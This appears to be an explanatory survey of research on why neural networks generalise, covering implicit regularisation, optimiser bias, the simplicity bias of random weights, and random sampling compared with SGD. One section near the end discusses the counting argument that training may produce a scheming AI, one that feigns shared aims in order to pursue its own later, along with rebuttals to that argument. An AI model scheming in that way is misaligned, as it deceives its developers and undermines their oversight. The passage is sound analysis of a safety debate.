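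Training from u = (0.01, 0.01) ends with w at about (0.016, 2.492), while training from u = (1, 1) ends at about (1.35, 1.82). *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues, 2017) proves that as the starting point shrinks towards zero, the end point approaches the solution with the smallest |w₁| + |w₂|, which is (0, 2.5) here. Minimising this sum tends to make many weights zero. The proof assumes infinitely small steps. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (Bartolomaeus and Rauhut, 2026) covers finite steps, SGD and products of more than two factors. It finds that finite steps have the same effect as shifting the starting point, and that this shift vanishes as the steps shrink.

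Matrix factorisation applies the idea to tables of numbers, such as viewers' film ratings with most entries missing. A matrix has rank r if every row is a combination of the same r rows, so a low-rank table of ratings depends on only a few tastes. The singular values of a matrix measure the strength of its separate patterns, and its rank is the number of singular values that aren't zero. The model is a product W = W₂W₁, which is a two-layer network without an activation function.

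Gunasekar and colleagues tried to recover a symmetric 50 × 50 matrix of rank 2 from 300 random weighted sums of its entries. Such a matrix has 1,275 free entries, so the sums alone don't determine it. Gradient descent on the entries, started from zero, gives the solution with the smallest sum of squares, by the same argument as in linear regression. This solution has no component outside the 300 measured directions. Gradient descent on the factors, started near zero with small steps, reconstructed the matrix well, although nothing in the model limited its rank.

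They conjectured that the factorised model always ends at the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. They proved this for measurement matrices that commute (A₁A₂ = A₂A₁), with infinitely small steps and a starting point approaching zero. Later work showed the conjecture is false in general. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (Arora, Hu and colleagues, 2019) found that with few observed entries, training reached solutions with a lower effective rank but a higher nuclear norm than necessary. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (Li, Luo and Lyu, 2020) constructed an explicit counterexample.

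Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, proved that in some problems training drives every norm towards infinity. This can happen because lowering a matrix's rank can require increasing its norm. For example, suppose three entries of a 2 × 2 matrix are known to be 1, 1 and 0, with the two 1s in opposite corners. Its two singular values always multiply to 1, so the matrix can approach rank one only if the missing entry grows without limit.

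Arora and colleagues showed that in a product of N matrices, a singular value σ changes at a rate proportional to σ^(2−2/N) times the strength of the gradient in its direction. If two directions have equally strong gradients but one singular value is 100 times larger, it grows 100 times faster at depth 2 and about 460 times faster at depth 3. With a single matrix, the two grow equally fast. The derivation assumes very small steps and factors that start at matching sizes, as they roughly do when all the weights start near zero. In experiments on 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 and 10, depths 3 and 4 recovered the matrix from fewer observed entries than depth 2.

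Li and colleagues describe the process as greedy. Training first finds the best rank-one matrix, then adds a second pattern only if that matrix doesn't fit the data, and so on. In the simplest case, where every entry is visible and all patterns start at a tiny strength α, a pattern of final strength μ appears after a time of about log(1/α)/(2μ), so a pattern of strength 4 appears in a quarter of the time of one of strength 1. The stages separate clearly only if the starting strength is tiny, although it doesn't have to be as tiny at depth 3 or more.

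### Other update rules choose other minima

The adaptive methods AdaGrad, RMSProp and Adam divide each weight's step by a running measure of the size of that weight's past gradients. In the regression example, the gradient for w₂ is always twice that for w₁. The division cancels this difference, so both weights move equally and training from (0, 0) ends at (5/3, 5/3). Wilson and colleagues prove a general version of this result for linear regression. If some solution has weights of equal size, each with the same sign as the correlation between its input feature and the labels, all three methods converge to that solution when they start from zero.

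| How the model learns from x = (1, 2) with target 5 | Final (w₁, w₂) | Output for the new input (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from (0, 0) | (1, 2) | 1 |
| Gradient descent from (3, 0) | (3.4, 0.8) | 3.4 |
| Gradient descent with penalty 0.1, any start | (0.98, 1.96) | 0.98 |
| Gradient descent on u, with w = u², from u = (0.01, 0.01) | (0.016, 2.492) | 0.016 |
| AdaGrad, RMSProp or Adam from (0, 0) | (1.67, 1.67) | 1.67 |

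None of these is the right answer in general, since one example can't determine two weights. But Wilson and colleagues constructed a classification task where the choice matters greatly. On new data, SGD makes no errors, while AdaGrad misclassifies every negative example, and these can be nearly half of the data. The first feature of every input is its class, +1 or −1, the next two are always 1, and every example also has either one or five features that no other example shares. Only the first three features are useful on new data, because the others never appeared in training. AdaGrad gives these three the same positive weight τ, so its output is 3τ for positive examples and τ for negative ones, and it classifies both as positive.

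They chose this task to be extreme, and one could equally design a task that suits adaptive methods, for example by making the true weights all equal. In their experiments on four real tasks, involving photographs, *War and Peace* and sentence parsing, the adaptive methods did worse than non-adaptive ones on new data, even when their training loss was as low or lower. These experiments are less conclusive than the theorem, because step sizes and other settings also affect how well the methods generalise.

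Muon, a newer optimiser for large networks, treats the weights of a layer as a matrix. Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi (2026), in *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent*, analyse an idealised version that sets all non-zero singular values of the gradient to 1 before each step. Each of their inputs is a matrix that combines a signal shared by its class with a "shortcut" found in that example only, which a classifier can use to memorise wrong labels. In a simulation with 100 examples and labels flipped with probability 45%, both this spectral method and gradient descent fitted every label after one step. When all the shortcuts lay along a common direction, the spectral method classified new examples almost perfectly, while gradient descent did so at close to chance. Gradient descent was much better at classifying new examples when the shortcuts pointed in many directions.

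A rough explanation is that the spectral method gives every direction in the gradient equal weight, so shortcuts that share a direction count only once against the signal, while 100 shortcuts in different directions count 100 times. Braun and colleagues also prove that a single spectral step can fit all the labels and generalise well, while further training leads to a classifier that generalises considerably worse, even though it makes no training errors along the way.

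### Where Guess and Check provably fails, and where it succeeds

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) tests the volume hypothesis with proofs about matrix factorisation. The task is matrix sensing, in which W* is an unknown low-rank matrix. Each training example pairs a measurement matrix Aᵢ with the label yᵢ = ⟨Aᵢ, W*⟩, the sum of the products of their matching entries. If Aᵢ contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros, the label is one entry of W*.

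The model is W = W_d σ(W_{d−1} ··· σ(W₁)), where d is the depth, σ is an activation function applied to each entry, and the width k is the size of the inner matrices. The width is always large enough for W to have any rank. The training loss is the average of (⟨Aᵢ, W⟩ − yᵢ)² over the n training examples. The generalisation loss is the average of (⟨A, W⟩ − ⟨A, W*⟩)² over a full set of measurement matrices A of length 1 that are perpendicular to each other and to every training measurement. In the regression example, where the training input is (1, 2), the test input would be (2, −1)/√5. This test is demanding because the training labels alone give no information about any of the answers. Guess and Check accepts a draw if its training loss is below a threshold ε.

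They proved one theorem about growing width and another about growing depth.

| | Width grows, depth fixed | Depth grows, width fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | Antisymmetric, such as linear, tanh or sine | Linear only |
| Unknown matrix W* | Any | Rank one, length 1 |
| Training measurements | Any | Must preserve the size of low-rank matrices |
| Prior | Independent, symmetric weights on the usual scale for initialisation | Gaussian, rescaled so that the product of the matrices has length 1 |
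| Guess and Check | Falls to chance | Becomes perfect, up to the training threshold |

"Chance" here means the result of a single random draw that ignores the training data. As the width k grows, the probability that a draw which fits the training data has a generalisation loss below any chosen level approaches the probability for an arbitrary draw. With a Gaussian prior, the difference shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k.

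This happens because each entry of W is the sum of contributions from k random hidden units. By the central limit theorem, the entries of a very wide model behave like independent Gaussian numbers, whose sums along perpendicular directions are also independent. For example, if w₁ and w₂ are independent standard Gaussians, knowing that w₁ + 2w₂ is 5 gives no information about 2w₁ − w₂. Rejecting the draws that miss the training labels therefore doesn't improve predictions of the test measurements. The activation must be antisymmetric, σ(−a) = −σ(a), so that positive and negative contributions cancel on average. With rectified linear units, whose outputs are never negative, entries in the same row would be correlated.

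Alexander and colleagues rely on an earlier theorem by Soltanolkotabi and colleagues to show that gradient descent can succeed in the same wide models. For linear activation, depth 2 and measurements that preserve the size of low-rank matrices, the theorem guarantees that gradient descent reaches a low generalisation loss with a probability that approaches 1 as the width grows. Together the two theorems give what Alexander and colleagues believe is the first proven case where Guess and Check is worse than gradient descent. But the guarantee for gradient descent requires starting weights whose variance shrinks at least as fast as k^(−27/2), while the prior for Guess and Check stays at the usual scale. The advantage may therefore come as much from the tiny starting weights as from gradient descent, as it does in linear regression.

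Depth has the opposite effect because a product of many random matrices is nearly always close to rank one. Each matrix stretches some directions more than others, and the differences compound. If each of 30 layers stretches one direction 20% more than the next, that direction ends up about 240 times as strong. A deep random model therefore has nearly the right rank before any data is used, and the rescaling gives it the right length. The training data is needed only to identify the correct rank-one matrix.

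Low training loss is enough for low generalisation loss if the measurements satisfy the restricted isometry property. This property means that for every matrix M of rank at most 2, the sum of the squared measurements ⟨Aᵢ, M⟩² is within a factor 1 ± δ of M's squared length. The difference between W and W* is nearly such a matrix, so it can't be large if all its training measurements are small. Alexander and colleagues prove that the probability that a draw that fits the training data has a generalisation loss above a constant times ε shrinks at least as fast as 1/d.

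Their experiments used 5 × 5 matrices of rank one, with 15 random measurements and eight trials per setting. A 5 × 5 matrix has 25 free entries, but one of rank one has 9 degrees of freedom, so 15 measurements give enough information to a method that favours low rank. Each trial used 100 million random draws to test width and a billion to test depth. At depth 2, Guess and Check got worse as width increased, until it was no better than a random draw, while gradient descent did well at every width. At width 5, Guess and Check improved between depths 2 and 10 and approached gradient descent's performance. The pattern was the same with a uniform prior, and with leaky rectified linear units, which the theorems don't cover. With ordinary rectified linear units, too few draws fitted the data for the experiment to be feasible.

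The width experiments required a rather loose fit. The threshold for training loss was 0.02, and a matrix of zeros would have a loss of about 0.04. The theorem holds for any fixed threshold, but Guess and Check might still generalise at each width if the threshold were small enough for that width. Alexander and colleagues rule this out only for a special case with linear activation, depth 2, a Gaussian prior and an unknown matrix that is zero everywhere.

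They also repeated the experiments with matrices of rank two and 22 measurements. Guess and Check again improved with depth, but gradient descent got worse in the deeper models. It found matrices with a lower effective rank than the true matrix, so a bias towards simple solutions can be too strong for the data.

The theorem about width refutes the volume hypothesis if the hypothesis is meant to hold for every overparameterised model. The theorem about depth refutes the claim that generalisation always needs gradient descent. Neither theorem gives an answer for any particular network in practical use. Both contain unknown constants, so we can't tell from them how wide or deep a model must be before they apply, and neither covers a model that grows in both ways at once. The theorem about width also keeps the training set fixed while the model grows, whereas large networks usually have large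 training sets. This could matter a good deal, because Pakman and colleagues found in small image networks that the advantage of gradient descent over random sampling generally shrinks as the training set grows.

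## How random weights favour simple functions

Counting arguments, such as the one about labelling photographs of cats and dogs, imply that neural networks should overfit, because most functions that fit the training data fail on new data. The same reasoning applies to functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer. The inputs have 2⁷ = 128 combinations, each with two possible answers, so there are 2¹²⁸ functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. If a training set gives the right answers for 64 combinations, 2⁶⁴ functions fit it, because the other 64 can be answered in any way. Only about one in 220 billion of these functions gets at least 58 of the other 64 right.

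Training sets a network's weights, and many settings of the weights can give the same function. A function that takes up a large share of weight space may therefore be a likely outcome, even if it is one of 2¹²⁸ possible functions.

A perceptron, a network with a single unit, shows how unevenly random weights can spread probability across functions. Suppose it has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is above zero. The weights come from a Gaussian distribution around zero. Both are positive a quarter of the time, which gives the function "x₁ or x₂". Both are negative another quarter of the time, and the output is then always 0. If the signs differ, the function also depends on which weight is larger in magnitude, which gives four more functions with a probability of 1/8 each. The remaining 10 of the 16 possible functions never occur.

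In this example, the number of input combinations with answer 1 is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) proves that the same uniform pattern holds for perceptrons of this kind with any number of inputs. With seven inputs, the number of combinations with answer 1 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 127, so the function that always answers 0 has a probability of 1/128, although it is one of 2¹²⁸ possible functions.

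### Random networks with seven inputs

A perceptron can't represent most functions, so its bias towards simple ones might only be a result of that limit. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, used a network that can represent almost all of the 2¹²⁸ Boolean functions of seven inputs. The network has two hidden layers of 40 rectified linear units. They drew up to 10 billion random settings of the weights and counted how often each function came up.

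The frequencies closely followed the formula P(r) = 1/(r·ln 2¹²⁸), where r is a function's rank from most to least common. By this formula, the most common function comes up about once in 89 draws, while the average probability of a function is 2⁻¹²⁸. Half of all draws give one of the 2⁶⁴ or so most common functions, out of 2¹²⁸ in total. The probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude, but most of this range is extrapolated, since 10 billion draws are too few to measure how rare the rarest functions are. Drawing the weights from a different distribution made very little difference.

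The common functions were all simple. The ideal measure of a function's complexity is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces its 128 answers, but no algorithm can compute this in general. Valle Pérez and colleagues instead used a measure based on file compression, which is low if the list of answers is repetitive. The size of the smallest logical formula for the function gave similar results. They compared the frequencies with a general bound from information theory,

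P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is the approximate complexity of the function f, and a and b depend on the network but not on f.

The bound only limits how common complex functions can be. It would also hold if all functions were equally likely, so the evidence for a preference comes from the experiment. It also doesn't imply that every simple function is common. *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (2018) makes the same point about its own theorem, which shows that random deep networks tend to give functions whose answers stay the same under large changes to the input. Such functions are simple, but some simple functions don't have this property. For example, a short program can produce 128 answers that alternate in a regular pattern, just as one can produce 128 constant answers.

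### Whether SGD finds functions in proportion to their volume

Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that SGD roughly follows these shares of weight space. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested the assumption by comparing two probabilities for each function f that fits a training set S:

- P_SGD(f|S) is the probability that SGD ends at f, starting from random weights.
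- P_B(f|S), the Bayesian posterior probability, is the probability that Guess and Check ends at f. It equals P(f)/P(S), where P(f) is the share of random networks that compute f, and P(S) is the share that fit S.

Their main experiment used a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. They trained it a million times on the same 10,000 images from different random starts, each time stopping as soon as it made no training errors. They counted two trained networks as the same function if both gave the same answers on 100 test images, so there were 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible functions.

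Guess and Check is impractical with 10,000 training images, so they estimated P_B with a Gaussian process. The outputs of a very wide random network follow a joint Gaussian distribution, as in the wide matrix models of Alexander and colleagues, and one can calculate their correlations without drawing any weights. This makes it easy to fix the outputs on the training images and sample those on the test images. The outputs for similar images are correlated, unlike the entries of those matrices, so the training labels provide information about the test outputs.

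The same few tens of functions, out of 10³⁰, accounted for 90% of the total probability under both SGD and the Gaussian process, and a function's two probabilities typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The agreement was much weaker when a fifth of the training labels were random.

| | True labels | 20% random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Average test error, SGD | 1.88% | 13.4% |
| Average test error, Gaussian process | 1.61% | 5.80% |
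| Share of SGD probability on functions that both methods found | 97.7% | 24.3% |
| Share of Gaussian-process probability on those functions | 99.96% | 99.3% |

Mingard and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the gaps in volume between functions. With true labels, a few functions have so much more volume than all others that the details of SGD hardly matter. Those details matter more with random labels, because no small group of functions dominates. If the Gaussian process is accurate here, SGD did considerably worse than random sampling would have.

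They also found strong correlations for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, for a recurrent network on film reviews, and for several variants of SGD. They conclude that the volume of functions is the main reason networks generalise at all, while the choice of optimiser and settings makes smaller, "second order" differences. These differences can still be large in practice. With Adam and the cross-entropy loss, the average test error was 1.13% with batches of 32 images and 2.67% with batches of 512. With squared error, larger batches did better.

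Pakman and colleagues object that the argument depends on strong assumptions such as infinite width, so it does not directly apply to the finite networks people use. The objection applies to the experiments by Mingard and colleagues, which compared SGD on a finite network with random sampling of an infinitely wide one. They mention earlier work that sampled finite networks by other methods and found larger differences from SGD. Later experiments with seven-input functions partly answer the objection, because a Gaussian process closely matched trained networks only 40 units wide. Direct sampling of finite networks avoids the infinite-width approximation, but has only been possible with very small training sets.

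SGD never reached the functions with high test error, so Mingard and colleagues could not measure how often it finds them. They could only conjecture that P_SGD keeps falling with rising error as steeply as P_B does.

Earlier papers also described SGD as a Bayesian sampler, but in a different sense. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) considers SGD with a constant step size, which moves to a minimum and then bounces around it. With suitable settings, the positions it visits approximate the posterior distribution near that minimum, but this doesn't explain why SGD reached that minimum rather than another. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) compares different minima. It points out that SGD would sample from a Bayesian posterior if its noise were constant and equally strong in all directions, which it is not in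 real networks. Even with ideal noise, reaching the long-run distribution might take impractically long. Mingard and colleagues stopped each run as soon as it made no training errors, so their explanation is instead that a search tends to find large regions before small ones.

### Networks without a strong preference for simplicity

The preference for simple functions depends on the architecture. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) drew random weights for many kinds of network with two inputs and plotted each network's output as a greyscale image. They measured each image's complexity by its frequencies (fine detail means high frequencies), the order of the polynomials needed to describe it, and how well it compresses.

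Almost all random networks with rectified linear units gave simple functions, whatever their depth or weight size. With tanh, sine or Gaussian activations, complexity rose sharply as depth and weight size increased. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low for every activation. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals in each layer, removed the effect of weight size. Multiplying signals together raised complexity, while network width had no effect on it.

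The same components matter in language models. Teney and colleagues used GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, with random weights to generate sequences of 100 tokens. The sequences were fairly repetitive, more so with rectified linear units and less so with tanh or sine.

Teney and colleagues also built a network that adds up sine waves with random strengths and has no bias towards any frequency. The functions it computes with random weights look like white noise. Gradient descent can train it like any other network, but it is practically useless on new data. So gradient descent alone doesn't guarantee generalisation, even from an ordinary random start.

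A preference for simplicity helps only if the right answer is simple. In another experiment, the input was a list of whole numbers, and the network had to decide whether dividing their sum by M left a remainder of at most M/2. A smaller M makes the answer change more often as the sum grows. Networks with rectified linear units learned the task for M = 10, but for M = 7 and M = 4 they could fit the training data and still failed on new lists. Some networks with other activations solved all three versions after Teney and colleagues tuned the signal strength, and the best strength was higher for the more complex versions.

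In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) weakened the preference for simple functions by increasing the spread σ of a network's initial weights, without changing its architecture. The network had seven inputs and ten layers of 40 tanh units. From each of 1,000 random starts, they trained it until it fitted 64 of the 128 possible inputs, then tested it on the rest. Networks with σ = 8 made far more errors than networks with σ = 1 on simple target functions, and both did badly on very complex ones.

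Even with σ = 8, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but random networks still usually gave complex functions because there are so many more of them. About 2ᴷ functions have complexity K, so if each has a probability of about 2⁻ᴷ, the total probability is the same at every level of complexity. The results for σ = 1 roughly matched this. If each function instead had a probability proportional to 2^(−0.9K), the total would grow as 2^(0.1K), and a random network would be 256 times as likely to have complexity 100 as complexity 20. A slightly weaker preference for simple functions can therefore change whether random networks usually give simple or complex ones.

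Another experiment prevented learners from using functions above a chosen complexity. Raising this limit beyond the complexity of the target function barely affected the networks with σ = 1, because they rarely picked the more complex functions it allowed. But it steadily increased the errors of a learner that picked at random from the functions that fit the training data.

Changing σ also changes where SGD starts, and large initial weights can by themselves lower test accuracy, as in the experiments of Das and colleagues. However, Mingard and colleagues predicted the results without simulating SGD. They multiplied the share of random networks at each level of complexity by (1 − ε)ᵐ, the probability that a function with error rate ε fits m random training examples. The product came close to the distribution of complexity among trained networks for both values of σ, which suggests that the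 volume of functions explains most of the effect. Test error also rose with σ and with depth on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, but those networks were too large for the same calculation.

Mingard and colleagues allow that SGD may also help. They expect it to matter especially for learning good internal features, which probably helps explain why networks outperform Gaussian processes and similar methods on large data sets.

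### How many examples a random network needs

*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) proves that Guess and Check generalises if random weights are likely enough to give the target function. Let p be the probability that one random draw of the weights gives a function equivalent to the target. The proof has four steps.

1. Call a function bad if its error rate is above ε. It gets one random example right with probability below 1 − ε, so it fits N independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)ᴺ, which is less than e^(−εN).
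2. Draw a list of T random networks before looking at the training data. The probability that any bad function on the list fits all N examples is below T·e^(−εN).
3. Guess and Check goes down the list and stops at the first network that fits. It never goes past the target, because the target always fits. The probability that the target is missing from the list is (1 − p)ᵀ, which is at most δ if T = ln(1/δ)/p.
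4. Choose N so that T·e^(−εN) is also δ. This gives N = (ln T + ln(1/δ))/ε, and inserting the value of T turns ln T into ln(1/p) + ln ln(1/δ).

Leaving out the last, very small term, the number of examples needed is about

N ≈ (ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ))/ε.

Suppose p is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the acceptable error rate ε is 5%, and the acceptable risk of failure δ is 1%. Then ln(1/p) is 69.3 and ln(1/δ) is 4.6, so about 1,480 examples are enough. The exact version of the theorem has 3·ln(2/δ) in place of ln(1/δ), which raises the number to about 1,700. Pakman and colleagues note that Berchenko, a co-author, made essentially the same argument in 2024.

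The formula doesn't include the number of weights. Applying step 2 to every function that a network with a million 32-bit weights could represent would instead give about 444 million examples. Guess and Check would need about 2¹⁰⁰ draws to find the target, though, so the theorem is about how much data it needs, not how long it takes.

Buzaglo and colleagues use a toy programming language to illustrate how a small target can have a large p. Each program is a string of bits with an "END" marker, and the computer ignores everything after the first marker. A long random string encodes a given 100-bit program, marker included, with a probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰, because the bits after the marker can be anything. If each program were counted only once, without the ignored bits, all programs would be equally likely and short ones would lose their advantage.

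In a wide network, unused units act like the ignored bits. Suppose a network with 5 hidden units can compute the target, and the network being trained has 100. Both have 20 inputs, one output and no biases, and each weight can take four values, including zero. A random wide network computes the target if 5 of its units copy the small network and the other 95 have outgoing weights of zero, whatever their incoming weights are. This fixes 200 of the 2,100 weights, so p is at least 4⁻²⁰⁰, and with the same ε and δ as before, about 5,900 examples are enough. A bound based on counting all possible wide networks would give about 58,000 examples.

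The theorem also directly supports the volume hypothesis, because the share of bad networks among those that fit the training set shrinks exponentially as the set grows. For p = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, ε = 5% and 5,000 examples, this share is almost certainly below one in a trillion. An optimiser that generalises badly in this situation must strongly favour a tiny part of weight space. Training that starts from weights that have memorised random labels may do this.

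This is compatible with the theorem of Alexander and colleagues that Guess and Check falls to chance in very wide models. In the example of Buzaglo and colleagues, every extra hidden unit has an outgoing weight that must be zero, so p gets smaller as the network gets wider. Going from 100 to 200 hidden units adds about 2,800 to the number of examples needed, so if the training set stays fixed while the width grows, the guarantee eventually becomes vacuous.

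Nobody knows p for a task such as recognising photographs, so it is hard to say how much the theorem explains about real networks. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated how small a network would have to be for their bound to match the error of ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, on ImageNet. Its layers would have to be about 5% as wide as ResNet-50's, giving it some 159,000 weights. The theorem requires that such a small network could do the task perfectly, which they can't confirm. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* points out that bounds of this kind assume a learning problem in which the prior already favours the functions that fit the data. Whether a function has a short description also depends on the architecture, which serves here as the language for describing functions.

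### What to count in arguments about AI goals

A similar counting argument appears in a debate about scheming, where an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims so that it can pursue its own later. According to this argument, which the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith discusses in a report, far more goals would give a system reason to scheme than would make it behave well sincerely, so training is more likely to produce a schemer. Belrose and Pope reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning predicts severe overfitting, which rarely happens. They attribute the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule of giving all possibilities equal probability if one knows no reason to favour any of them.

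Some critics agreed that it makes little sense to treat all goals as equally likely, but still thought the large number of goals compatible with good training performance was some reason for concern. Others rejected the comparison with overfitting. They argued that overfitting is rare today because people have worked for decades to find networks and training methods that avoid it, so its rarity is not evidence about a problem that nobody has solved yet.

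The experiments with random networks give this last reply some support. Tanh networks with large weights, and networks with no preference among frequencies, overfit, and Teney and colleagues suggest that rectified linear units and residual connections became popular partly because they favour simple functions. But this doesn't justify a count that treats all goals as equally likely. *counting arguments in ai safety* describes counting arguments as holding only when there is no strong reason to expect the rarer outcome, and an uneven distribution of weights over functions can be such a reason.

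Belrose and Pope's comparison therefore undermines arguments that count functions or goals one by one, but not arguments that measure the share of weight space each kind takes up. An argument of the second type about scheming would need to estimate the share of weights that both fit the training data and produce a schemer, and how closely the results of training match such shares. Experiments on seven-input functions and handwritten digits can't provide those estimates. A general preference for simplicity doesn't settle whether training would produce a schemer either, because a harmful goal may be as simple as a harmless one.

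## Networks found by random sampling compared with trained networks

Mingard and colleagues used an infinitely wide network to estimate what random sampling would find. Guess and Check avoids this approximation by sampling the finite network itself. Researchers draw random weights until they have found enough networks with no training errors, say 2,000, and then average those networks' test accuracy.

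Each draw is independent, which makes the procedure slow but easy to interpret. The average test accuracy of the kept networks estimates the average over all weights that fit the training set, with each region counted in proportion to its volume. The share of draws that fit estimates the total volume of those weights.

A function that answered at random would get n two-class labels right with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so fitting 16 images would take about 65,000 draws and fitting 32 would take 4.3 billion. At a million draws per second, 32 images would take a little over an hour and 64 would take about 585,000 years. With ten classes, even 30 images would need about 10³⁰ draws. Peleg and Hein note that random networks can be biased towards giving every image the same answer, which makes very small training sets harder to fit than this rule implies. The number of draws needed still grows exponentially,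 and their main comparisons used at most 32 digits or 24 CIFAR-10 photographs.

### Whether random networks do as well as SGD

Chiang and colleagues used Guess and Check to test whether generalisation depends on the optimiser, and found test accuracy comparable to that of SGD. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights, and drew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1. The training sets had 2 to 32 images from two classes of CIFAR-10 or of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

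In *Loss landscape is all you need*, the slides of a talk on the work, Chiang, Ni and colleagues add that the sampled networks did much better than linear models. They also note that the same network can fit all the training images while misclassifying 10,000 test images. Very bad minima therefore existed, but random sampling hardly ever found them.

The experiments with larger training sets and more classes used two other optimisers that work without gradients. Pattern Search changes one weight at a time, and Random Greedy Search tries random points near the best weights found so far. Both generalised about as well as SGD. This is evidence that networks trained without gradients can generalise, but the slides include the caveat that it doesn't directly support the volume hypothesis. Both methods improve on their current weights step by step, as gradient descent does, so their chance of ending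 in a given region need not be proportional to its volume.

Chiang and colleagues compared SGD with Guess and Check only among networks with similar training losses, calculated after rescaling the weights. Without this restriction, according to the slides, "SGD would perform much much better", because most sampled networks had higher losses.

Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment with 16 training digits, eight zeros and eight sevens, and used each method to collect 2,000 networks that fit them. They ran SGD for 60 epochs with batches of two images and a fixed step size. When its weights started between −1 and 1, as in the original experiment, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on test digits and Guess and Check averaged 82.8%. The standard method, Kaiming initialisation, gives smaller weights to units with more inputs, so that signals keep roughly the same size from layer to layer. With this initialisation,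 SGD reached 96.3%, while Guess and Check stayed about the same.

Large starting weights hamper SGD because they make the network's outputs very large from the start. LeNet has five layers of weights. Drawing them between −1 and 1 instead of between −0.2 and 0.2 makes the outputs 5⁵ = 3,125 times as large, if we ignore the constants each unit adds. This doesn't change which output is larger, so it makes no difference to Guess and Check. But for SGD, the influence of a training image is proportional to 1/(1 + eᵐ), where m is the output for the right class minus the output for the wrong one. If m is 0.01, this is about 0.5. If m is 3,125 times as large, it is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. SGD then practically stops once it has classified every training image correctly, even if some of them are very close to the boundary between the classes.

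With proper initialisation, SGD had an error rate of 3.7%, compared with 17.2% for Guess and Check. Guess and Check still beat chance, which would give an error rate of about 50%, by 33 percentage points, compared with 46 for SGD. In this experiment, volume accounts for a good deal of generalisation, but SGD adds a lot to it.

The two groups agree that SGD does better on average, but disagree about whether the average is the right comparison. It is the right one for judging whether a trained network is typical of the networks that fit the data. Chiang and colleagues asked more narrowly whether SGD helps in any way other than by lowering the loss. This is a reasonable question, because a network can keep lowering its cross-entropy by moving the boundary away from the training images even after it has classified them all correctly. Some of SGD's advantage may therefore come from the loss, and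 a search that accepted only low normalised losses might share it.

However, SGD also did better in the narrower comparison. After one epoch from the standard initialisation, its networks had normalised losses similar to those of the sampled networks, and they were more accurate on test digits at the same loss.

Peleg and Hein also started SGD from 500 networks that Guess and Check had found. These networks already classified all 16 training digits correctly, and their average test accuracy was 82.5%. SGD improved nearly all of them and raised the average to 95%. The results looked the same as those from an ordinary random start. Peleg and Hein conclude that networks as good as those SGD finds take up only a small part of the volume of networks that fit the training data.

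By contrast, in experiments by Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas, plain SGD could not repair networks that had first memorised random labels. One likely reason for the difference is that SGD could still lower the loss of the sampled networks, even though they made no training errors. Their outputs were small enough for the gradients to be useful, and they had no memorised labels for SGD to undo.

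### A dispute about normalising the loss

Chiang and colleagues also found that wider sampled networks did better, and took this as a sign that good minima gain volume as networks grow. Peleg and Hein showed that this conclusion depends on how one rescales the loss.

Some rescaling is necessary because larger weights alone can lower the cross-entropy. Let g(x) be the difference between the two outputs for an image x. Chiang and colleagues replaced it in the loss by

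γ(x) = g(x) / (‖W₁‖·‖W₂‖ ··· ‖W_L‖),

where L is the number of layers and ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights in a layer. Peleg and Hein instead divided g(x) by the steepest slope of g that they found at any training or test image. If g never changes by more than S per unit of distance, an image x is at least |g(x)|/S away from the boundary. Dividing by the slope therefore gives roughly a distance, although not a guaranteed one, since g may be steeper somewhere between the images.

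The product of the layers' sizes overestimates the slope, and the overestimate tends to grow with width. A layer that passes on 4 directions at their original length has size 2, and one that passes on 16 has size 4, but neither stretches any signal. Over five layers, the wider network's product would be 32 times as large, though its slope would be the same. It would have the same γ only if its training images were 32 times as far from the boundary. Comparing networks of different widths at the same γ therefore selects wide networks with unusually large margins, which tend to generalise better.

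At a given loss, wider sampled networks did better under the first way of rescaling and worse under the second. Peleg and Hein therefore base their main conclusions on average test accuracy, which needs no rescaling. This accuracy hardly changed with width.

### The effects of width and depth

Peleg and Hein tested how width affects networks found by SGD and by random sampling. They varied LeNet from 269 weights to the usual 43,746 for MNIST, and also varied the width of a fully connected network and a small ResNet. The images were digits and CIFAR-10 photographs of birds and ships. For each of four training sets, they compared 100 networks per method that fit the training data. SGD's test accuracy increased with width in every case. The accuracy of sampled networks stayed about the same, apart from a slight gain among the narrowest LeNets on photographs. The share of random draws that fit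 the training set also stayed constant.

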